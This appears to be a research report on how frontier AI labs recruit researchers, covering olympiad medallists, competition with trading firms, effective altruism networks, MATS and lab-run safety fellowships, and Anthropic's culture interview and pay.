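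Labs also recruit medallists to write training data for their models. In 2025 xquant found adverts offering people with IMO-level ability up to $65 an hour to write proofs, which was poor pay for people who could work at a trading firm. At least some of the jobs appeared to be at xAI.

### Competition with trading firms

Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, wanted the same people long before AI labs. Das found 47 medallists at one of them, Jane Street, compared with 38 at OpenAI. Both trading firms and labs need people who can find patterns in noisy data and write fast, reliable code. The overlap has grown as trading firms have adopted machine learning.

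*The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* (Amann, 2026) reports that top trading firms are now making million-dollar offers to new graduates and PhDs. A recruiter told Amann that the market divides into "pre-OpenAI and post-OpenAI". *월가·실리콘밸리 '수학천재' 영입전…신입 연봉 100만달러 시대* (김, 2026) reports that more typical packages for beginners at leading AI and trading companies are between $350,000 and $500,000. OpenAI's $295,000 was only the base salary, so its full offer, with equity and bonuses, may well have been in that range.

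Trading firms try to recruit people before they graduate. *硅谷与华尔街争抢20多岁数学天才* (红星新闻, 2026) reports that Optiver fills about 70% of its graduate jobs from its interns and plans to fill all its junior jobs that way. A headhunter cited in the report said the head of a profitable trading desk might offer an intern $700,000 to come back. A lab that waited for these students to finish a doctorate would lose many of them, which may be partly why OpenAI built a programme for undergraduates.

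The labs can offer more than money. Davies suggests in *Morning Coffee*, a column for people who work in finance, that they give researchers the feeling of taking part in a scientific revolution, while a trading firm may ask them to cut microseconds from a transaction. That advantage may be fading. McMurray reports in *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left* that Iain Dunning, who heads AI at Hudson River Trading, said in June that the labs had become less of a threat to his recruitment because they have "become big tech". Dunning competes with the labs for recruits, so he has a reason to say this.

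Surveying students who have offers from both kinds of employer could be a good way to test why people join AI labs. These students have similar abilities and are often offered comparable pay, so it would be easier to see differences in what they believed about AI before choosing. There is no known survey of them.

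## What part have effective altruism networks played in staffing the labs?

Among the main American and British labs, Anthropic has the closest documented ties to effective altruism (EA). Some of its founders, early investors and senior staff belonged to the movement or had close friends in it. OpenAI took $30 million from an EA funder in 2017 and gave the funder a board seat. Google DeepMind's ties are looser. EA organisations have pointed job-seekers towards all three companies, although many people in the movement think it is wrong to work there. It is much less clear how many researchers arrived this way.

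### Founders and their friends

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg finished his thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, three years before the movement's founders in Oxford settled on the term "effective altruism". EA therefore can't explain why DeepMind began with a founder who worried about safety, though it may have influenced who joined later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on one group of friends. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. He then ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. In early 2017 Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. The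 Amodeis left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and Karnofsky took a job there in January 2025.

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give away at least 10% of one's income. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was the 67th. She was once married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinities. She moved into AI in 2018, when few philosophers did. But both pledges are more than ten years old, and another early signatory has since disowned the movement.

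These friendships probably affected who got Anthropic's first jobs, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the founders' other connections. Several founders knew one another from physics, so an early recruit might have heard about the company from a former colleague who had no interest in EA.

### Grants and investments

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the grant to OpenAI as $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on the board for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee the company's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

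Open Philanthropy also disclosed Karnofsky's engagement and his housemates. Five months later, it stopped publishing such relationships by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It wanted to protect the privacy of its staff and the people it funded, but the change made later ties harder for outsiders to trace.

Some critics blame Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI for helping to create a company that sped up AI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone who had checked messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky said there was effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to start. Without it, OpenAI would probably have looked for new investors sooner or asked its existing donors for more. This is plausible because OpenAI was already more than a year old when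 it received the grant. But the board seat may have reassured people who worried about AI and were deciding whether to work there, which would matter more for staffing than the money.

Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of EA's biggest donors. Another was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it.

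People with ties to EA also had a formal role in governing Anthropic. The company created a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can, at least in theory, exercise significant control over it. In early 2025 its members included Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. The third member, Kanika Bahl, led a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Her link to the movement is weaker, because she worked in global health before EA existed and a charity need not share its donors' philosophy.

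### From student group to lab

Effective altruism (EA) recruits heavily among the kind of people labs want to hire anyway. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) cites 2019 survey figures showing that most members were between 25 and 34, more than 90% had a degree, and one in five had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. So a Stanford graduate who belonged to an EA student group and now works at OpenAI might have ended up there without the group.

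The movement may have had more effect on what these people chose to work on. Taillandier interviewed people in and around EA, mostly between 2016 and 2021, when AI safety was still an obscure subject. A computer science student told her that EA's arguments about AI had at first seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how much the lives of future people matter. A professor said he would lose his funding if he worked on AI safety. EA gave students a reason to enter the field at a time when there were few conventional ones.

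Members meet at student groups, in shared houses and at EA Global conferences, where employers can take part in a fair. They also argue at length on web forums that lab employees read and post on. Some members later attend MATS or a similar programme.

The non-profit 80,000 Hours helps people with this interest apply for jobs. It publishes career guides and podcasts, gives free individual advice, and runs a job board that has listed openings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, appeared on one of its podcasts and gave advice to people who wanted to work at an AI company. The organisation also acts as a headhunter, and wrote in a 2026 recruitment notice that roughly half the people eventually hired in its searches had never been in its database.

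80,000 Hours has an indirect financial link to the labs. It discloses in a footnote to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky's wife owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader deciding whether to work at Anthropic would want to know this, although it doesn't show that anyone changed the advice to suit the companies, and much of the advice is critical of them.

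### How the community holds together

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) uses ethnography, the close observation of a group's practices, to study how this community sustains itself. It covers online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members were drawn to EA, to the study of threats to humanity's survival, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Recruitment and research reinforced each other, as forum debates and career advice brought in newcomers who could then contribute their own papers and forecasts. As members took jobs in technology companies, universities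 and policy organisations, the community gained influence over how other people thought about AI.

Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads forum debates about doing the most good, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads papers on making those models safer. They say this approximates "a very real personal and professional path". But they studied forums, forecasts, papers and prizes, not the labs' hiring decisions, so their work can't show how many employees followed that path.

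*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. This helps a small field hire quickly, because someone usually knows the applicant. It also favors people who already have friends in the field, and it could produce a safety team whose members all learned the same arguments in the same places.

### Should a safety group help AI companies hire?

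*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a letter its author sent to 80,000 Hours, objecting that the job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety jobs. The author argued that OpenAI, by building ever larger models, had pushed Google and others into copying it, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing the same. The author also complained that some of the advertised jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work, and that applicants got no warning about OpenAI's past behaviour.

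Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours defended the listings in February 2024. He wrote that a job at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even if the job had nothing to do with safety.

Within months, OpenAI had made that position harder to defend. Several senior safety researchers resigned that spring, citing a lack of support. The company had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. OpenAI had also used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. A forum writer then urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the job board altogether, saying the board was probably the largest channel for EA talent into the company.

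The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that the board would still list its jobs in information security and direct safety work, and no others. He argued that even a reckless company should protect its models from theft.

Another critic doubted that anyone capable of good safety work at OpenAI would need a job board to learn that the company was hiring. If few such people exist, a listing may mainly reassure applicants who had doubts. 80,000 Hours answered that a listing was not an endorsement, and it reworded its disclaimers. The critic is probably right that nobody needs help finding OpenAI, but applicants may need help identifying which of its teams do serious safety work. A selective list can help with that if the people who compile it judge the teams well.

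80,000 Hours also changed its written advice. In 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risks, and counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. The current version says "some roles" instead, and warns that wanting to influence the company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job. Koehler (2024), announcing the revision for 80,000 Hours, wrote that the past year's events had made the organisation more concerned about work at these companies.

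80,000 Hours' overall recommendation is now "it's complicated". It still favours jobs in safety research, governance and security, because people inside a lab have better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues. It also thinks a responsible lab can set an example. Anthropic published a policy for scaling up its models safely in 2023, and OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. For most other jobs, from improving models to marketing, 80,000 Hours advises people to stay away unless they greatly trust the company's leaders.

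Even safety work can speed up AI development, since models that are easier to control are also better products, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it still reduces risk on balance. The organization gives little weight to the excuse that somebody else would take a harmful job anyway, since a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best.

80,000 Hours, which sends people to work at the labs, warns that lab employees "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions" and that colleagues can change a newcomer's mind through social pressure instead of good arguments. It advises recruits to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit.

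The network has also begun to appeal to people who already work at the labs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. The network therefore draws people out of the labs as well as into them. An EA *Opportunities Board*, for instance, contributed to recruitment by listing a $325,000 job at OpenAI forecasting catastrophic risks.

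### FTX, OpenAI's board and the EA label

Bankman-Fried's charitable fund spent heavily on EA and longtermist projects in 2022. His company FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund dissolved, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The movement lost a major source of money and was embarrassed by its association with its most famous donor.

A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had been dishonest with it. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had held posts at EA organisations, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and he replaced the board. EA's part in the dismissal may have been smaller than its critics believed. Adam D'Angelo, a director with no obvious connection to the movement, also voted to remove Altman, and the others needed his vote. But whatever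 its cause, the fight soon came to look like a referendum on EA and AI safety.

After these two events, people who worked in AI had good reasons to avoid calling themselves effective altruists. One member complained that avoiding the label made the damage worse, because the movement lost the people whose reputations could have helped it.

In 2025 *Wired* asked about Anthropic's connection to the movement. Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the term, and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

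Members of an EA web forum objected. One set out the evidence of Anthropic's ties to the movement at length, including the pledges, the investors, the trustees and Karnofsky's new job. This member didn't mind if the Amodeis rejected the EA label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement, and feared that it might be just as evasive when more was at stake. Another member pointed out that Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky had called themselves excited about effective altruism on their wedding website in 2017, though some found it unfair to bring that up.

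Others defended the two women, arguing that EA had been a different movement when Dario Amodei and Askell signed their pledges, and that a person can care about doing good without belonging to a particular social group. The quotations made up 44 words of a long article that itself described several of the ties.

Perhaps the most useful account came from an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee found the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", but far less so than an actual EA organisation. They thought Amodei's quoted remarks were misleading on their own, but sympathised with anyone who has to answer a journalist looking for hypocrisy. Amodei may well have described her own views accurately, but readers who saw only those remarks would have underestimated how many of her colleagues came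 from the movement.

During the dispute, a forum member also worried that groups hoping for donations from Anthropic's co-founders might go easy on the company. The co-founders have reportedly pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and EA causes could receive a good deal of that. The risk has grown since Anthropic became a $1 trillion public company. Even so, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

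### Criticism from outside the movement

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace effective altruism and related ideologies to eugenics. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it share the same assumptions, and both distract from harm that AI already causes.

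In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. She also noted that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from the safety field, which could lead readers to mistake a niche view for a consensus. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, objects to the movement's self-image, pointing out that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

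Other critics worry about the quality of the research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that safety researchers built their own intellectual community outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that people outside the community can check their claims.

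Taillandier and colleagues found a less united movement than many of its critics describe. Their interviewees disagreed about whether AI deserved priority over diseases such as malaria, and an Open Philanthropy researcher thought the leaders' growing interest in threats to human survival had put them out of touch with other members. Concern about advanced AI also extends well beyond EA. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has presented safety as a basic part of engineering. This evidence weakens the claim that a single ideology controls the field, but not Ahmed's point about funding, because a divided movement can still leave other problems short of money.

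### How many lab employees are effective altruists?

It is unclear whether anyone has measured the share of lab staff who identify with EA. In the 2025 dispute, a forum member who defended Anthropic admitted not knowing the share there. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that Anthropic's newly rich employees include open effective altruists, others "hiding in plain sight" and some who are merely curious. He gave no numbers, and employees who don't disclose their ties to EA would be hard to count.

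A survey of lab staff would do better to ask, anonymously, whether they had belonged to an effective altruism (EA) student group, taken advice from 80,000 Hours or received a grant from an EA funder, and whether they would have applied to the lab without that contact. Asking only whether they are effective altruists would be less reliable because, since the collapse of FTX, some who share the movement's beliefs may say no.

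The share of effective altruists among Anthropic's staff has probably fallen as the company has grown, unless it became much more selective about beliefs. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. Even if all 940 had been effective altruists and none had left, they would now make up only 18% of the staff. If a third of them had been, Anthropic would have had to hire about 1,450 more effective altruists in 21 months to keep the share at a third. The share could still be high on the safety teams, where effective altruists most want to work.

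The route from EA networks to the labs may also be changing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that junior technical jobs now make up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and that managers put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy. Fewer students may be able to go straight from an EA group to a lab, while people with years of experience at EA organisations may find it easier to join one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character after almost seven years at the funder.

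Effective altruism networks may keep their influence even if their share of the staff falls. People who joined in 2021 or 2022 have had longer to rise to senior posts, and senior staff help decide who gets hired.

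## How do AI safety fellowships lead to lab jobs?

A safety fellowship is a short funded programme in which a newcomer does safety research under an experienced mentor. Many mentors work at frontier labs, so a potential employer can see the fellow's work over several months. By the end, the fellow often has a paper and a reference from someone the labs trust. Anthropic has hired more than a third of the people who completed its own programme. No reliable figure is known for how many fellows from independent programmes get jobs at frontier labs.

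The main independent programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). It began as a small pilot in late 2021, with roots in effective altruism, and now places about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the fellows' median age is 27, about 15% have a PhD and 20% have no bachelor's degree.

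### Getting into MATS

MATS made offers to 126 (5.7%) of the 2,203 people who applied to its summer 2026 programme, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Shortlisted by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
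| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS uses a language model to screen applications and then score the remaining ones against written criteria. About three-quarters of applicants wanted to do experimental research. For them, research skill makes up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics is a fifth of the technical part, or 7% of the total, so an olympiad medal probably helps less here than in OpenAI's early-career programme. MATS also cuts the research score by 40% if an applicant's experience is far from the mentor's subject, which could substantially lower the score of a physicist new to AI.

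MATS also scores applicants' views by asking them to rank the risks from AI and comparing their answers with a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the list, and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. Most of this gap arose before mentors saw any applications. Agreement may partly reflect knowledge of the field. Even so, people who reach a lab through MATS have already been through a selection process that favours certain views of AI risk.

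Connections matter too. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. But people with such references have often worked in the field already, so the reference itself can't explain the whole difference.

MATS (2026) also checked whether its selection methods picked out the best researchers. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted fairly well who got in but had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. Mentors rate only the people who were admitted, so the test may still have kept out weak programmers. Application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A lab that hired from CVs and tests would probably face similar uncertainty, which is a good reason to watch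 people work before hiring them.

### Working with a mentor

Applicants who score well enough choose which mentors to apply to, and the mentors can set their own tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has asked applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes a further trial, in which about 32 people join a five-week online programme and about eight of them continue to twelve weeks in person.

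MATS's *Google DeepMind* lists what mentors from the lab want in fellows, including skill in coding, experimental design and clear writing. The mentors also want fellows who see the development of superhuman AI as "one of the most significant events in human history" and intend to devote their careers to making it go well.

The main MATS programme lasted twelve weeks in summer 2026 and offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals, a research manager and a $12,000 budget for computing power. About 75% of fellows stay for a further six to twelve months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, roughly 80% of those who apply for this extension are accepted, which implies that nearly all fellows apply. A fellow who stays can work with a mentor for nine to fifteen months, longer than OpenAI's six-month residency.

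Mentors can later recruit their fellows even if they have no vacancy when the fellowship starts. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers jointly run a large group of projects, and in *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, MATS tells applicants that fellows on these projects often end up at those two companies or at Redwood Research, a non-profit. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023 under Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic. MATS reports that she published a prize-winning paper on steering a language model's behaviour, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored MATS fellows. Her career fits Schneider's cycle because she now helps choose later recruits.

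Most fellows don't get a lab job easily. Mentors in one earlier cohort thought 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could be first author of a paper at a top conference, and 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team.

### Where fellows end up

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. This was made up of 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

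MATS later reported that about 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that this included independent researchers living on grants. In 2024, MATS said it was looking up where each person worked, mostly from public information, so the 80% figure may depend less on who answers surveys. MATS now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The share may have fallen because recent fellows are still looking for work or because jobs have become harder to get.

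These figures don't show how many alumni work at frontier labs. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked about this, MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally put themselves in the alignment category, and promised separate data. MATS has since reported more than 200 alumni at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also a British government institute and several non-profits.

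A broader study also doesn't show how many fellows joined the labs' safety teams. Its author looked up 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which concentrates on AI governance. About a fifth had done more than one fellowship. Only 12% had done another one beforehand, so most had come from outside these programmes. When a reader asked how many worked at frontier labs, the author gave a quick estimate of 4.5%, or about 30 people. This excluded everyone on the labs' safety teams, which are the jobs that the technical programmes mainly prepare people for. Because the estimate was quick, the true number outside those teams could be somewhat different.

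### Does a pretraining job count as success?

Two of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and improving it generally makes the model more capable. A third person also ticked "AI capabilities" but was working with start-ups meant to improve safety. MATS originally listed five people in this category, then removed two who hadn't completed the programme in the period the survey covered, leaving three, or about 4% of respondents.

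The number is small, but it is relevant to an old complaint. Kidd (2023) acknowledged the complaint, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, that programmes like his speed up AI by "encouraging talent that ends up furthering capabilities". If the complaint is right, donors who wanted to reduce AI risk have paid to train people who make AI more powerful.

Kidd has since gone further than 80,000 Hours and argued that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to steer models, and it then helped make ChatGPT popular. Kidd was undecided whether this work had sped up AI unnecessarily, but he thought somebody else would soon have done it.

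His argument is weaker for pretraining. Human feedback was at least meant to make models safer, while a pretraining team's main job is to make the next model better. A safety-minded member of that team might notice a danger colleagues missed. One of the two alumni also described the job as "alignment and pretraining". But MATS exists to reduce risk, so it should want some evidence of such benefits before it counts the job as a success.

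What the person would have done without the fellowship also matters. One alum said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

### Training or signalling?

Fellows may get jobs because of what they learn, or because the fellowship shows employers how good they already were, which economists call signalling. In 2025, 123 former fellows answered another MATS alumni survey, perhaps 28% of all fellows up to then. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor.

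MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three answers had 75 mentions in total. In the 2024 survey, alumni who had got past a first interview were asked how MATS had helped. Skill was again the most common answer, at 49%, compared with 38% for achievements that employers could easily recognise.

Alumni may not be good judges of this, since employers rarely explain why they chose someone. MATS also warns that people who did well were more likely to answer the 2025 survey. Employers who know that MATS rejects about 94% of applicants also learn something about a fellow from admission alone, before the fellow has started any research.

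The MATS waiting list could provide better evidence. In summer 2026, MATS wait-listed 63 shortlisted applicants who narrowly missed an offer. Comparing their later careers with those of people who narrowly got in would show roughly how much the programme helped. To separate skill from signalling, researchers could give both groups the same task a year later and have judges mark it without knowing who had been a fellow. If the two groups did equally well but the fellows had better jobs, signalling would be the more likely explanation.

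### What employers want

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, non-profits, government bodies and other organisations. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise new staff, even when they had money to hire, so they wanted people who needed little help. The evidence they trusted most was having worked with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher whose standards they knew, ahead of degrees, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

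A mentor's reference seems to matter more than the alumni surveys suggest. But a mentor can only honestly recommend someone who has done good work, and employers also wanted abilities that a fellow might develop during the programme. The hardest of these to find was "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions without constant guidance.

Employers disagreed about how long a fellowship should last. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave less time for research.

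Some employers also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. These might be less informative than employers hope. MATS found that when mentors rated its fellows on four qualities, the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors had formed one overall impression of each fellow.

At frontier labs, a fellowship is more likely to lead to a research job than to a job putting safety methods into products. Product work requires making a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly give this work to their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of the work.

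Labs can also pay more than most of the other organisations that hire fellows. Kidd said that safety researchers at the labs earn as much as their colleagues. He estimated that a new recruit could expect about $370,000 a couple of years ago, and he estimated pay for research scientists at FAR AI, a non-profit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000.

MATS runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships help employers. But labs have started their own fellowships, so they evidently see some value in them.

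### Fellowships run by the labs

Anthropic launched its Fellows Program as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and each cohort now lasts four months. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. If all 200 had finished, at least 70 would have joined. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a job offer.

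Much of the selection happens before the fellowship begins. Kidd recalled an acceptance rate of about 2%. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 applicants would become fellows, and about seven of those 20 would join Anthropic.

Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Like OpenAI's residents, fellows learn research standards from a possible employer, and they may absorb its view of which problems matter before they see how anyone else approaches those problems.

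The programme has also expanded beyond safety. Rumage lists five areas of work, including machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, both of which can make models more capable. The number of former Anthropic fellows would therefore no longer be a reliable count of new safety researchers.

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship in April. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so it has no hiring record yet. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and guidance from OpenAI mentors, but they can't use the company's internal systems. OpenAI can therefore judge their research but not how well they navigate its code, a skill that MATS's interviewees considered essential at frontier labs.

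## How do labs test applicants' values, and what do staff moves show?

Anthropic interviews every candidate separately about values and usually rejects those who fail. Even so, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that newer recruits have come for the money. By 2025 Anthropic was hiring far more engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than it lost to them. Its reputation for safety probably helped, but the company was also growing faster than its rivals and offering shares that later made many of its staff rich.

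### Anthropic's culture interview

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that an employee nominated for the task conducts what Anthropic calls the culture interview. A former employee told her that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them. Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder version about safety decisions that might reduce revenue.

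Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had a culture interview "since day one", but two former employees told Mills that the stock question was not always part of it. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. Someone who applied for a software job complained in Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2023) that interviewers had asked about the applicant's personal beliefs on effective altruism. This is one anonymous account, from someone who did not get the job. But if interviewers often asked about effective altruism, the interview would have favoured people who already knew the movement.

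The most detailed description of how a lab tests values is *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, published by interviewing.io, a company that sells interview practice. It draws on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026 and describes an hour with non-technical interviewers that several candidates compared to therapy. The interviewers ask about times when the candidate's values came under pressure, or when the candidate gave up a strongly held belief, and then ask how it felt. They also pose ethical dilemmas with no clear answer. Interviewers apparently respond better to thoughtful disagreement with Anthropic than to praise.

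Recruiters told interviewing.io that most candidates fail at the culture interview. Exponent, another coaching firm, says recruiters warn people that they can pass the technical rounds and still be rejected on culture. Both firms profit when an interview sounds hard to pass, but The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek, also reports that failing the culture interview all but rules a candidate out. According to interviewing.io, the interviewers try to reach a consensus, and the hiring manager decides if they can't. A manager could in theory overrule a culture interviewer who has doubts.

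Anthropic also checks motives at other stages. Recruiters ask about them in the first phone call, and the company asks referees how the candidate handled ethical friction at work. *Recruiter, G&A*, Anthropic's advert for someone to hire finance, legal and personnel staff, listed "screening out candidates who don't align with our values" among the duties. The application form asked why the person wanted to work at Anthropic and suggested an answer of 200 to 400 words.

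Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, which gives him a reason to hire carefully. He also says he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What other labs look for

OpenAI's adverts for its residency and early-career jobs focused on ability, especially reasoning and programming, though OpenAI may well ask about values later in the hiring process. Google DeepMind's mentors at MATS come closer to Anthropic's approach, since they want fellows who share their view of how much superhuman AI matters. But they are choosing people for safety research, and a DeepMind manager hiring someone to speed up model training might not care whether the applicant shares that view.

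Meta's recruitment drew attention in 2025 for its offers. Mark Zuckerberg often approached leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind himself, according to the news site OODA Loop, but that doesn't show what Meta asked them once they were interested. Anthropic's interview is much better documented than anything comparable at the other three companies, so ranking the four by how much they care about a recruit's beliefs would be unfair.

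### Amodei's worry about money

On August 3, 2026, Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei was concerned that new hires were joining for the money instead of the mission. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relays the same report but gives no evidence that Amodei said anything like what is in the title.

The sums involved make the worry reasonable. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and at the initial price the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, had stakes worth over $100 million. Early employees raise the average considerably, and a typical recent recruit probably owns far less, but The Decoder reports salaries of up to $850,000.

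Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay with candidates, one of Mills's sources said. Amodei also refused to match Meta's largest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers Meta hadn't approached. Both policies may deter people who want the highest pay, but they do little to deter those who would be delighted with the standard offer.

When recruits choose Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, Amodei also asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. In a November essay that Fore quotes, he says many people joined for such a reason. He was blunter about the method in 2024, saying that after five such explanations "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

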